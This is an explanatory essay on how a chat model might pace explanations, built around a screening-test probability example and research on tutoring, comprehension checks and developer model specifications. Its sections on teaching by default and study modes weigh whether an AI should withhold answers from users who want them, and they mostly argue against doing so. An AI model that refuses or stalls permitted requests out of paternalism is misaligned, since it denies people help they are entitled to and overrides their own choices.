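# How an AI should pace explanations to what a particular person understands

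## What pacing an explanation involves

Pacing an explanation means using evidence about the person receiving it to choose the size, order and timing of its steps, and to decide when to move on. Teachers and private tutors do this constantly, mostly without thinking of it as a separate skill. Large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, face the same choices whenever someone asks them to explain something. The person asking, here called the learner, may be a pupil with homework or a patient with a letter from a clinic.

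Suppose the letter reports a positive screening test for a rare disease. Of 1,000 people who take the test, 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive. So do 89 of the 990 who are healthy. Of the 98 people who test positive, then, 9 are ill, or about 9%.

Many people, including doctors, find this hard to believe. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) describes giving 160 gynaecologists the same figures as percentages, with breast cancer as the disease, at the start of a training session. 60% answered that a woman who tests positive has an 80% to 90% chance of having cancer, and 19% answered 1%. In an earlier experiment, which he recounts in an article for the Association for Psychological Science, the most common estimate among German doctors was 90%.

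The test catches 90% of the people who are ill (its sensitivity), and the learner has understandably mistaken this for the chance that someone who tests positive is ill. That chance is the share of ill people among everyone who tests positive, and many of those who test positive are healthy because there were so many healthy people to begin with.

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* (Steib, Krauss and colleagues, 2023) expresses it as a function of the base rate *b* (the share of people who are ill), the true-positive rate *t* (the sensitivity) and the false-positive rate *f* (the share of healthy people the test flags).

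chance of illness after a positive result = *t* · *b* / (*t* · *b* + *f* · (1 − *b*))

With *b* = 1%, *t* = 90% and *f* = 9%, this comes to 0.009 / 0.0981, or 9.2%. Few people work this out unaided. Steib and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of participants solved problems of this type when given probabilities, and 24% when given counts of people instead. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, found a larger effect among physicians, who were right in 10% of cases with probabilities and 46% with counts. Counts are clearly the better format, although physicians given counts were still wrong in more than half of cases.

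### Two replies and four decisions

Now a learner writes to a chat model that the test catches 90% of cases, so a positive result must mean a 90% chance of being ill. One possible reply delivers everything at once:

> The chance is only about 9%. You need Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate (1%), the sensitivity (90%) and the false-positive rate (9%). Of 1,000 people, 9 get a true positive and 89 get a false positive, so 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill.

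That explanation is correct, but it introduces three technical terms, a rule, five new numbers and a division without addressing the learner's reason for saying 90%. The learner may well memorize "9%" and still hold the old belief.

A reply that proceeds in steps starts with a smaller question. The model might ask the learner to picture 1,000 people taking the test, 10 of them ill, and to say how many of the 10 it would catch. The learner can use their own 90% to get 9, so the conversation begins from something they have right. Next the model brings in the 990 healthy people the learner has left out, explains that the test wrongly flags about 9 in every 100 of them, and asks how many false alarms that makes. A learner who gets to roughly 89 can then say who is among the positive results and, finally, work out the figure of 9 in 98. If the learner objects halfway that a healthy person can't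 test positive, the model has found the real gap in their understanding and can address it before continuing with the arithmetic.

The all-at-once reply is better for a nurse who knows what a false-positive rate is and has only forgotten the formula. The choice between the two replies should depend on the learner state, meaning what the learner knows, wrongly believes and is unsure of at that moment, so a model that cut every explanation into six small pieces regardless of who was asking would not be pacing it.

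Pacing comes down to four decisions: how big a step to take, in what order, with how much help, and when to move on.

Step size is the amount of new material a learner is given before having to do anything with it. The right size depends on the learner as much as on the subject. A statistician can take in the whole calculation above as one step, while a beginner may need four, one of which may be the idea that a test can give a healthy person a positive result.

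Order matters because some ideas depend on others. The division 9/98 makes no sense to someone who hasn't yet counted the false alarms. Human tutors mostly settle the order in advance. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, a review of research on one-to-one teaching, VanLehn reports that when students don't bring their own list of tasks, tutors tend to follow a script that goes from simple to difficult, and adjust their pace to their sense of the student's progress.

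Tutors adapt most visibly to a student in how much help they give. When a student can't do a problem at all, VanLehn writes, tutors do most of the steps themselves and explain as they go. Once the student has even a little competence, they switch to scaffolding, which is temporary help that brings a task within reach, such as a hint before a hard step, feedback after an attempt, or a question about why a step was right. They withdraw this help as the student improves, which is called fading. In the screening test example, a model could fill in all four groups of people, fill in the ill and leave the healthy to the learner, or just ask what happens to the 990 healthy people. VanLehn notes that novice tutors sometimes prompt too much, which reduces both the student's errors and the student's learning. Over-help means doing work for learners that they could have done themselves, and an observer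 can mistake it for a successful lesson.

A tutor also has to decide when to move on. According to VanLehn, tutors typically go to the next type of problem after two or three correct answers in a row on the current one. If they move too early, the next step depends on one the learner never understood, and if they move too late, they waste the learner's time and probably try their patience. To judge the timing, a tutor needs some kind of comprehension check, which is anything the tutor does to find out whether the learner has followed. Having explained something clearly is not enough evidence of this because, as VanLehn summarizes, students "rarely master a concept or skill from just an explanation". He says even professors who have lectured for years don't realize this.

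### Understanding, feeling, and success with help

What should a well-paced explanation leave behind? Understanding, obviously, but two other things pass for it easily.

Someone who understands the screening test can work out the 9 in 98 on their own, explain why the healthy people matter, and handle different numbers. Feeling that you understand is a belief about yourself, and it may be wrong. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) uses "illusion of understanding" only when that belief doesn't match what the person actually understands, and warns that even good explanations can produce it. When asked "do you understand?", people report this feeling, which studies of tutoring have found to be a misleading guide.

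Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, gave 85 students and recent graduates one of four versions of a chat assistant to use on two tasks, getting an academic concept explained and solving a logic puzzle. After each task, participants rated their own understanding and answered an open question that a researcher graded. Those who used the plain chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 on average but earned 1.90 out of 3. On the puzzle they earned 1.40 out of 4. Both grades were the lowest of the four groups. Participants whose version gave guided hints scored more than one standard deviation higher on the puzzle. The differences in concept grades were small enough to be due to chance, so the puzzle result is the stronger evidence.

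Succeeding with help is different from understanding. A learner who reports "9 in 98" with the model's table on the screen has shown only that they can read the table. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which assisted performance, unassisted performance and self-rated success diverged. Adults who were not skilled players finished an endgame of Othello, a board game, either alone or with an AI assistant that knew the best move and would give it on request. Those with the assistant ended with an average of 27.26 discs out of 64, against 21.52 for those without. Everyone then played two new endgames alone. The group that had used the assistant was ahead by only 0.25 discs, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, yet rated their own success higher than the others did (2.95 against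 2.51 on a seven-point scale).

Among the assisted players, those who scored higher with the assistant tended to score lower without it. One assisted player began with "where?!", typed "now?" four times, and narrowly won with 33 discs, but averaged 24 without the assistant.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports something similar for logic puzzles, where people's performance with AI systematically overestimated their later performance without it. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more.

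Finding out what a learner has kept requires an unassisted test, in which the help is taken away. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give a solution to anyone who typed "answer?". The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three additional problems. If learners also take an unassisted test before the lesson, the difference between the two scores is the learning gain.

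If a test repeats the lesson's own numbers, a learner can pass it by remembering "9%". A transfer question asks the learner to apply what they learned to a new problem, which can be similar to the lesson or very different from it. Siyan and colleagues used new boards of the same game. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, used problems that differed more from the lesson. They taught medical students to interpret screening tests and then asked them about defective materials and faulty tax returns, which require the same reasoning.

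In the running example, the transfer question keeps the same test but makes the disease more common. If 100 of the 1,000 people are ill, what does a positive result mean? The test catches 90 of the 100 and flags 81 of the 900 who are healthy, so a positive result means illness in 90 of 171 cases, about 53%. The question is useful because the answer depends on how the learner understands the problem. A learner who still confuses the share of ill people who test positive with the share of positives who are ill will say 90%. One who memorised the earlier result will say 9%, or that a positive is usually a false alarm, which is no longer true.

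This question is imperfect because, as Steib and colleagues point out, changing only a number produces another calculation of the same type, which a learner can do by rote. They instead asked for the direction of the change, either without giving figures to calculate from or under time pressure. Trainee teachers, who had diagrams to help them, got 64% of these questions right; guessing would have got 33%. But when the change was in the base rate, being able to do the original calculation did not predict who got the direction right, and Steib and colleagues suspect that intuition is enough there. So it seems wise to ask for the direction, the number and the reason.

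The timing of a test matters as well. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, 231 medical students started at about 69% correct on problems like this one. Right after a 15-minute video they reached 86% or 87%, depending on the method taught, and a month later they were back at 68% to 72%. They took the last test at home without supervision, which may explain some of the drop. Few studies of AI tutors test learners again later. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutoring by language models and finds 10 that measured human learning directly and one that tested either transfer or retention after a delay.

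### How a chat model is trained, and what it can see

A chat model begins as a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a huge collection of text. This makes it fluent, but not yet much use as an assistant. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes the usual next stages. Developers first train the network on example answers to requests, so that it learns to answer in the same way. They then use preference training, in which people rank several answers to the same request, a second network called a reward model learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preferred and rejected answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the procedure in statistical terms, as inferring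 a hidden scale of value from noisy human judgements. Türkoğlu reports an early case in which people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size. However, the rankings measure how helpful a reply seems to the person rating it, which is a poor guide to whether a learner has understood.

Adjusting a model towards answers that score well is a form of reinforcement learning, and the score can come from a program instead of human preferences. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) distinguishes preference training, which relies on a learned judge, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which relies on something like a unit test or an exact match with a known answer. Türkoğlu cites a model whose accuracy on a mathematics competition exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training with verifiable rewards. A program can also check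 that a reply about the screening test ends in 9/98, but it cannot check from the reply alone whether the learner could now reach that answer unaided. Adak and colleagues also observe that a model rewarded for correctness tends to give the whole solution, whereas a good tutor often holds it back.

In a typed conversation, the finished model has only the text to go on. A tutor across a table can see a frown or hear someone hesitate before saying "yes". Tutors also communicate through their own pauses. VanLehn describes some who signal an error by waiting a moment before they start to explain. Unless the software adds the time to each message, the model can't tell whether a reply took the learner five seconds or ten minutes of puzzling. Adding the time may not help much either. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested models with timestamps in the conversation, and then also stated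 how long had passed. The extra information brought most models' decisions about when to use a tool no closer to human judgement, and the few that improved did so by at most 4%. This evidence is indirect, because the conversations did not involve tutoring.

A model also can't rely on learners to speak up when they don't understand. VanLehn reports that students took the initiative 146 times in 28 hours of typed tutoring, and more than a third of those were quick checks such as ending a sentence with "right?". That left about 3.3 substantial questions an hour, even though these were medical students on a high-stakes course who had good reason to ask. Most of what a model finds out about a learner's state will therefore have to come from what it asks the learner to do.

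## Whether the person wants to learn or wants the answer

Asking people to do part of the work makes sense only if they came to learn something, and many people who write to a chat model did not. Suppose three people ask what a positive result means if a test catches 90% of cases. The first is a patient who wants the answer so they can decide whether to take a day off for a follow-up appointment. The second, whose mother tested positive, can't see how a good test could be wrong so often and wants to follow the reasoning. The third is a medical student with an exam on Friday who wants to be able to solve such problems alone.

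The patient needs the figure in a form they can act on. Their chance of being ill is about 9%, so they are probably healthy, but they are nine times as likely to be ill as before the test and should keep the appointment. The person with the worried mother needs the count of 1,000 people, in steps that suit them, and perhaps a question to find out where they are stuck. Once they can say why the healthy people matter, they have what they wanted. The medical student needs to practice with gradually less help and then try a new problem alone, such as the one in which 100 people in 1,000 are ill.

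Only the student needs a fully paced explanation, but the patient still needs a short one. Someone who believes the chance is 90% may think "9%" is a mistake if it comes with no explanation, and a sentence about the 89 healthy people who also test positive takes seconds to read. People also change their minds partway through about what they want, so a patient who wanted only the answer may hear "9%" and ask why.

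### Four hard cases

A doctor with a patient in the room types the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate and asks for the chance of disease. The doctor wants a result, and a request to picture 1,000 people would only slow them down. It may still be worth asking whether 1% is the right base rate for this patient. If the patient's symptoms put them in a group where 10% are ill, the answer is 53%. The model needs the reply to get the figure right, so this is a clarifying question rather than a check of the doctor's understanding. Gigerenzer's gynaecologists give some reason to worry about the doctor's understanding too, but the model can offer to go through the reasoning after the clinic closes.

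An epidemiologist who asks how the calculation changes when the same person takes two tests wants to follow the reasoning in large steps, and will be annoyed by a question about how many of 10 ill people a test catches. Correct use of technical terms is better evidence of expertise than a job title, since most of those gynaecologists got the basic question wrong. The model can start with large steps, switch to smaller ones if a message contains an error, and stop asking questions if the expert objects to them.

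A student with homework due tonight wants an answer to write down, but may well also want to learn to solve such problems alone, which is the purpose of the homework. If there is only one problem, working through it in steps takes a few minutes, so there is probably time to do so even with the deadline. With twenty problems and an hour left, there isn't time, but the model could work one problem in full and leave a similar one to the student. If an adult student refuses even that, the choice is theirs, though handing in the model's work as their own also misleads a teacher. The case for deferring to a child's choice is weaker.

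Sometimes a person asks to be taught and, four questions later, writes "just tell me". They may be lost because the steps are too large or bored because they are too small, and in either case another hint would probably make things worse. They may also have run out of time. Giving the answer and offering to carry on from there respects the latest request without assuming that the person has given up on learning. But if they said at the start, "don't give me the answer, even if I beg", the model would be right to remind them of that once. If they still want the answer, refusing is hard to defend, because they have now considered the matter twice.

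### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long descriptions of how their models should behave, and both address the gap between what people ask for and what they are trying to achieve. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, lists five things for Claude to attend to in a request: the person's immediate desires, their final goals, the unstated standards a reply should meet, their autonomy, and their wellbeing. For a student who asks for an answer tonight, the immediate desire is that answer and the final goal may be to pass the course.

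Askell and colleagues write that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Their example is someone who asks for a piece of code and might not want to learn how to write it. They say this changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in the person's interest. So Claude should normally give the answer, and teach only when it has a reason to, preferably one the person has given. Relying on inference gives Claude a good deal of discretion, which they limit by warning it against assuming too much about what someone "really" wants and asking it to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

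The test of reflection settles the coder's case more easily than the student's, because the student could reflect at two different times and reach different judgements. The next morning, the student might be glad to have slept, but during the exam they might wish the model had withheld the answer.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives almost the same example, a request for code that might call for a detailed explanation or just code that runs. It handles such cases with defaults, called guidelines, which context can override without the user having to say anything. OpenAI preferred to put as many instructions as possible at this level, to avoid being paternalistic. Another rule applies quite directly to "just tell me", since a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person if the two conflict.

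OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026 and again on 29 October, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no later revision up to 24 November. The August changes clarified what a model should do with a false or unsupported premise, such as our patient's 90%. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions, so that they can use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. One of the revised Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These aims can conflict when someone writes "just tell me", because another question might strengthen their understanding, but they have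 chosen to be given the answer.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the guidance most relevant to this conflict. OpenAI says that a model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, fails people where they most need it, but that one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. It recommends that the model consider how the person might respond to information they lack or a chance to think, and raise this with them where appropriate. For example, if someone is about to send an angry email they might regret, the model may help them reflect, but it should not act as if they had already reached the conclusion it predicts.

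In the student's case, this would allow the model to mention that the exam will have problems like this one, but not to withhold the answer based on that prediction. The email is an easier case because most people would rather have been warned. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

These documents describe intentions. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might not always behave as they intend, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits the same.

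### Study modes

Another approach is to let people say they want to be taught. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to its Gemini app the following month.

OpenAI launched study mode as a set of instructions for its ordinary model, written with teachers and learning researchers. The instructions were to find out the learner's level, offer hints and questions before solutions, and check understanding along the way. OpenAI chose instructions because it could revise them quickly. It accepted that the results would be inconsistent and said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Google built Guided Learning on LearnLM, a family of models it had adapted for teaching. Guided Learning works through a problem step by step, asks open-ended questions and adds diagrams, videos and quizzes.

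The student can leave either mode and get the answer within seconds. A ChatGPT user could switch study mode off in the middle of a conversation, and at launch OpenAI gave parents and schools no way to lock it on. A Gemini user can open an ordinary chat.

In such a mode, the learner has less say, at least under the published rules. OpenAI's 2025 ranking puts instructions from the company or a developer above the user's, so the model should keep following an instruction to hold back solutions even when a user says "just tell me". Askell and colleagues give similar powers to operators, the companies and individuals who build products on Claude. An operator can stop users from changing how Claude behaves, and Claude should generally follow a restrictive instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it. A school could therefore set up a tutor that doesn't hand out answers, and students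 would know they were using one.

### The argument for teaching by default

Some people would like chat models to teach without being asked. Their argument has four premises.

1. People have an interest in their own competence.
2. At the moment of asking, they give that interest too little weight.
3. A model can tell when this is happening.
4. When it is, the model is justified in slowing the person down.

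Competence is worth having, but nobody can be competent at everything, and choosing what to leave to others is part of running one's own life. The patient may never have to interpret another screening test, and learning how would take an evening that they could spend on something else. The premise is most convincing for people who need some understanding to use the answer at all, such as a doctor who has to advise patients about positive results every week.

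The evidence that people give competence too little weight is weaker than it looks. The assisted Othello players in Siyan and colleagues' experiment misjudged how much they had learned, which is different from caring too little about learning. A person can know that they are learning nothing and be content with that. Still, someone who overestimates what they have learned will see no reason to ask for a lesson. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* takes a similar worry much further, arguing that people who deal with superhuman AI could go on feeling in control while their actual power to affect the world shrinks. This argument is theoretical and concerns future systems, so it is a reason to distrust the feeling of being in control but has little bearing on homework.

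The three people at the start of this section sent identical words, so a model can't tell from the message alone which of them wants to learn. Earlier conversations can help if the product stores them, and a mention of Friday's exam would make the person's aim clear. But someone who asked for a statistics lesson on Monday may want only a number on Tuesday, and Mowshowitz notes that the revised Spec warns against overgeneralizing from a user's history. Teaching everyone can also annoy more people than it helps, as when nine in ten people who send a certain message want only a result.

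Even if the model correctly predicts that a person would benefit from a lesson, imposing it without their agreement burdens them for their own good, which philosophers call paternalism. How objectionable that is depends on the size of the burden. A lesson offered below the answer takes a moment to ignore. A question before the answer makes a frightened patient wait, and refusing to answer until the patient has tried takes the choice away altogether. Defenders of teaching by default can fairly reply that no default is neutral, because a model that always answers at once also steers people towards relying on it. This seems right, but it only supports making the lesson as easy to get as the answer, not making the answer hard to get.

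The argument for holding back solutions is strongest when the person has said they want to learn, or has enrolled in a course whose tutor holds back solutions. For everyone else, it supports only offering to help them learn. Even with a willing learner, how much to hold back depends on how well that person learns from struggling.

### Inferring, asking, or leaving it to a setting

When a model correctly infers what someone wants, the person loses nothing, and many requests leave little doubt. Someone who writes "Quick, what's the figure?" wants the result, while someone who writes "I keep getting these wrong" wants to do better alone. A reply can also serve both aims by giving the 9%, adding the sentence about healthy people, and offering a practice problem. A learner who has seen one answer has lost little, because the model can make up another problem with new numbers in a second. Homework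 is an exception, because the student has to solve the assigned problem.

The case for asking is that people usually know whether they want to learn or just want the answer, even though they are poor judges of whether they have understood something. "Do you want just the figure, or shall we work it out together?" takes seconds to answer and leaves the decision with them. The question still interrupts them, and a simple calculation shows when it is worth asking. Let *p* be the probability that the person wants to learn, *L* the loss to a learner who is simply told, *D* the delay to someone who wanted a result and got a lesson, and *q* the inconvenience of being asked.

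expected cost of telling = *p* · *L*

expected cost of teaching = (1 − *p*) · *D*

Asking is worthwhile when it causes less trouble than either telling or teaching would on average. Suppose, purely for illustration, that telling someone who wants to learn causes trouble equivalent to losing 180 seconds (*L*), teaching someone who wants the answer is equivalent to losing 120 (*D*), and asking is equivalent to losing 10 (*q*). If half of the people who send a message want to learn, the average is 90 seconds for telling and 60 for teaching, so the model should ask. If only 5% want to learn, the average for telling is 9 seconds, so the model should just answer. The calculation assumes that people answer the question in line with their own interests, which anyone who accepts the argument for teaching by default will doubt.

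That doubt is the best reason for a setting. People can choose one while they are thinking about the exam, and it still applies late at night when they want to go to bed. A setting also makes the model predictable. OpenAI made this argument for written defaults in 2025, saying that deriving the right style from general principles on the fly was impractical and made models' behaviour harder to predict. A year later, according to Newsroom America, it retired most of its detailed style guidance and left style to adapt to what people prefer, so it now evidently relies more on inference.

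However, one setting may not suit a whole conversation. The medical student may want a lesson on false positives but only a direct answer when asking for the date of the exam. A setting also helps only those who turn it on, and learners make little use of optional tutoring tools, so in most conversations the model will still have to infer what the person wants or ask.

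## What shows that someone has understood

Once a model has decided to teach, it has to keep judging whether the learner is following. Suppose it has just told the person whose mother tested positive that the test also flags 89 of the 990 healthy people. The learner may write nothing back, say "yes, I follow", ask a question, put the point in their own words, answer a question about it, or solve a new problem. All of these are evidence of understanding, but some are very weak evidence.

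### Common ground

People in conversation rely on common ground, meaning what each of them takes for granted and assumes the other does too. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that what someone says becomes part of common ground only when speaker and listener reach a shared belief that the listener has understood it well enough for "current purposes". Clark and Schaefer call this process grounding, and they studied it in recordings of casual British conversations.

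Listeners give evidence of understanding in five main ways, which Clark and Schaefer rank roughly from weakest to strongest. A listener can keep paying attention, go on to a relevant reply, say "uh huh", show what they took the speaker to mean (by paraphrasing, for instance), or repeat the speaker's words exactly. A relevant reply can reveal more than its low rank suggests. In one recording, someone asks who evaluates a property, and the other person says the building society's surveyor does. The answer shows a misunderstanding, because the question was about who decides the sale price.

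How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) reports that callers to British directory enquiries repeated back the number the operator gave them more than 70% of the time. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of a man arranging to meet someone. If he hates being stood up in public, he will want strong evidence that the other person has understood the arrangement. But evidence takes effort, and Clark and Brennan argue that people try to keep their combined effort as low as they can. The two people may also want different amounts of evidence. A father teaching his five-year-old to work a machine may go on testing him long after the boy thinks he has understood.

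How much a tutor should check depends on how much harm a misunderstanding would do and how much trouble the check would be. The patient who will keep the follow-up appointment anyway needs hardly any checking. The person with the worried mother probably needs one check, when the explanation reaches the false alarms, because the rest depends on them. The medical student needs to solve a new problem alone, since the exam will require that. The tutor doesn't need to ask any of them how to divide 9 by 98.

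A listener in the same room can say "okay" at exactly the right moment without interrupting, but Clark and Brennan point out that this is difficult on a keyboard. When a learner stops typing, an AI also can't tell whether they left because they understood or because they gave up. Typed text stays on the screen, so a learner can reread it, but they can also copy from it, which makes repetition even weaker evidence of understanding.

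Clark and Schaefer were concerned with whether a listener knows what a speaker means, but an explanation has to achieve more than that. A learner can know exactly what "89 false alarms" means without seeing why it makes illness less likely. Exact repetition tops the ranking because it suits items like the book number "F six two", which, unlike "9 in 98", has nothing to understand beyond the characters.

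### What students said and what they knew

*Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) compared several of these kinds of evidence with students' marks. The students were 27 undergraduates on a research methods course at Memphis State University. Each had two sessions, with different tutors, on topics that students on the course usually find hard. The three tutors were graduate students who knew the subject well but had tutored only a few times before. Ten of the 54 sessions had audio problems, which left 44 to analyse.

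Questions like "Do you understand?" made up 35% of the tutors' questions. Students said yes 57% of the time, said no 7% of the time, and didn't answer the other 36%. Person and colleagues also graded students' answers to questions about the subject itself. They then calculated the correlation between each kind of reply and students' exam scores and final grades, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

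| What students did | Exam score | Final grade |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes to "do you understand?" | .07 | .05 |
| Said no to "do you understand?" | .42* | .20 |
| Gave complete answers | .32 | .43* |
| Gave wrong, vague or no answers | −.52* | −.49* |
| Asked questions (total number) | −.22 | −.34 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Students who often said they understood did no better on the exam than the others. Those who more often said they didn't understand had higher scores, which makes sense because it takes some knowledge to notice a gap. The best guide to students' understanding was the quality of their answers, especially how many were wrong, vague or missing.

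Students whose questions were more often about reasons, methods or consequences tended to have higher exam scores (a correlation of .44). The number of questions a student asked was not much use as a guide, and if anything the students who asked more had lower grades. A model can therefore take a question like "would it be different if she'd had symptoms?" as a good sign of understanding, but only 22% of the students' questions were of this kind.

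The study had only 27 students, so the true correlation behind the .07 could plausibly be anywhere from about −.32 to .44, and the one behind the .42 anywhere from .05 to .69. The study also compares students with one another, so it shows that people who say yes a lot are not better students, but it doesn't test whether someone who said yes to a particular explanation had understood it. Only 10% of the exam questions were on material from the tutoring sessions. Testing whether a tutor can tell what a student has understood requires comparing the tutor's judgement with what the student believes at the time.

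### Tutors who assume the best

Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, compared pupils' understanding with their tutors' estimates of it. Eleven undergraduates in biology or nursing taught eighth-grade pupils how blood circulates. Twice during each session, the pupil drew blood's path through the body while the tutor drew the path they thought the pupil had in mind. Each tutor taught one pupil freely, then only prompted another to explain more, without supplying any content. Equipment failures left 15 pairs with usable data.

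Tutors noticed 63% of the cases where a pupil lacked a correct piece of knowledge, but only 7% of the cases where a pupil held a wrong idea. In the running example, such a tutor might well notice that the learner has forgotten the healthy people, but would probably miss a belief that healthy people can't test positive.

Tutors did little better at judging a pupil's overall picture of the circulation. They were right 82% of the time when the pupil had the most accurate picture and 15% of the time when the pupil had any other. The 82% is unimpressive because a tutor who assumed that every pupil had the most accurate picture would have scored 100% on those pupils. When tutors taught freely, they made that assumption every time and spotted none of the wrong ideas. When they only prompted, they made it 65% of the time and spotted 13% of the wrong ideas. This suggests that getting pupils to talk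 helps, but there were only five pairs in the free condition, and the tutors always prompted second, after some practice.

Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2010), in *Do Tutors' Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment*, found the same bias in Germany among 22 biology students who each taught one seventh-grader. By the end, 36% of the pupils had a correct picture of the circulatory system, but the tutors thought 82% did. On a multiple-choice test, pupils misunderstood 43% of the concepts, while tutors expected them to misunderstand 26%. The paper cites Chi and her co-workers, who attribute such errors to tutors' habit of judging pupils from the standpoint of their own, correct knowledge.

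In the German study, pupils understood the circulation better when their tutors could predict their test answers accurately (a correlation of .59). This may be because good diagnosis leads to good learning, but a tutor who expects right answers will also seem accurate whenever the pupil has learned a lot.

Professional teachers may be little better than university students at judging what a pupil has understood. *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) compared 21 biology teachers, who had taught for 13 years on average, with 25 university students as tutors. The researchers scored each pupil's picture of the circulation from 0 to 11, with 10 and 11 for a correct one. By the end of the session, the pupils averaged 7.9, while the tutors put them at 10.1. Teachers overestimated their pupils by 2.0 points and university students by 2.3, a difference that could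 be due to chance. The teachers did have a better idea of how far to trust their own judgement. Those who felt more accurate were more accurate, which was not true of the university students.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help tutors judge what a pupil understands. In *Benefits for Processes Cause Decrements in Outcomes*, Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2013) gave 20 of 39 inexperienced tutors about 45 minutes of training in explaining less and asking more. The trained tutors drew out an average of 71 gaps and mistakes from their pupils, compared with 32 for the others, but were no better at predicting pupils' answers to a 16-question test (8.1 correct predictions, against 8.2). Herppich and colleagues suspect that teaching in an unfamiliar way used up the attention tutors needed to take in what they heard. A chat model can reread the whole conversation before judging what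 the learner understands, but it has to treat a wrong answer as evidence of what the learner believes, not just as something to correct.

### Why people say yes

Learners sometimes say they understand to be polite, because "I don't understand" can sound like a criticism of the explanation. Saying it also means admitting ignorance. Tutors are polite too. In *Pragmatics and Pedagogy*, Person, Kreuz and colleagues (1995) found in transcripts of research methods and algebra sessions that tutors typically asked vague questions such as "Are you with me?", which students could hardly get wrong. In one algebra session, a tutor asked a seventh-grader whether they had any trouble with a certain kind of word problem. The student said not really and, when the tutor asked again, no. The tutor then asked the student to write the equation for a problem in which Dan earned $56, twice what Jim earned. The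 student said, "Ah, I can't write the equations."

Person and colleagues point out that people normally believe one another about things like what they had for lunch, and are usually right to. Learners are less reliable when they report what they understand, because they are working at the edge of their knowledge.

People may be less likely to say they understand out of politeness when the tutor is a computer program, but they can also sincerely believe they understand when they don't. The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to overestimate how well one understands how something works. Someone may feel sure that they know how a zip works until they try to explain it. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that trying to explain one thing can also expose the illusion about something unrelated. Asking for an explanation may therefore make learners less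 sure of their understanding in general, so the tutor has to look for the gap in what the learner wrote, because a drop in confidence doesn't show where it is.

The 1994 results fit both reasons. They also showed a weak pattern in which average students said yes most often, about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for A students and 52% for the weakest. Person and colleagues suggest that students have to master some of the material before they can judge what they are missing, but the pattern needs to be replicated.

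If a learner says they don't understand, a model can reasonably act on that at once. If they say they do understand, the model should get them to do something with the idea before relying on their answer for anything important.

### Writing a diagnostic question

People who understand are likely to answer a diagnostic question differently from people who don't. "Do you understand?" isn't diagnostic, since both groups mostly say yes. A question also isn't diagnostic if the learner can answer it by repeating the explanation. If the model asks "So why is the chance only 9%?", the learner can scroll up and reply "because most of the people who test positive are healthy". They may understand that or may just be copying it.

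To check understanding, it is better to start from a wrong belief the learner probably holds and ask about a case where that belief leads to a different answer from the correct reasoning. One question in the test that Herppich and colleagues used in 2013 is what the heart does, and the options are that it pumps the blood, cleans and filters it, or supplies it with oxygen. Each wrong option corresponds to a particular misunderstanding, so a wrong answer also suggests what to explain next.

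For the learner who thinks the answer is 90%, the transfer question with 100 ill people in 1,000 seems a good choice, because the right answer there is 53%. But a learner may also say 90% by reasoning that ten times as many ill people means ten times the chance, and ten times 9% is 90%. These two mistakes need different explanations.

The answers differ when 50 people in 1,000 are ill. The test is positive for 45 of the 50 ill people and about 86 of the 950 healthy people, so 45 of the 131 people who test positive are ill, or about 34%.

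| Answer | What the learner probably did |
|---|---|
| 90% | Confused the share of ill people who test positive with the share of positives who are ill |
| 45% | Multiplied the earlier 9% by five |
| 9% | Repeated the earlier answer |
| 5% | Gave the share of people who are ill and ignored the test result |
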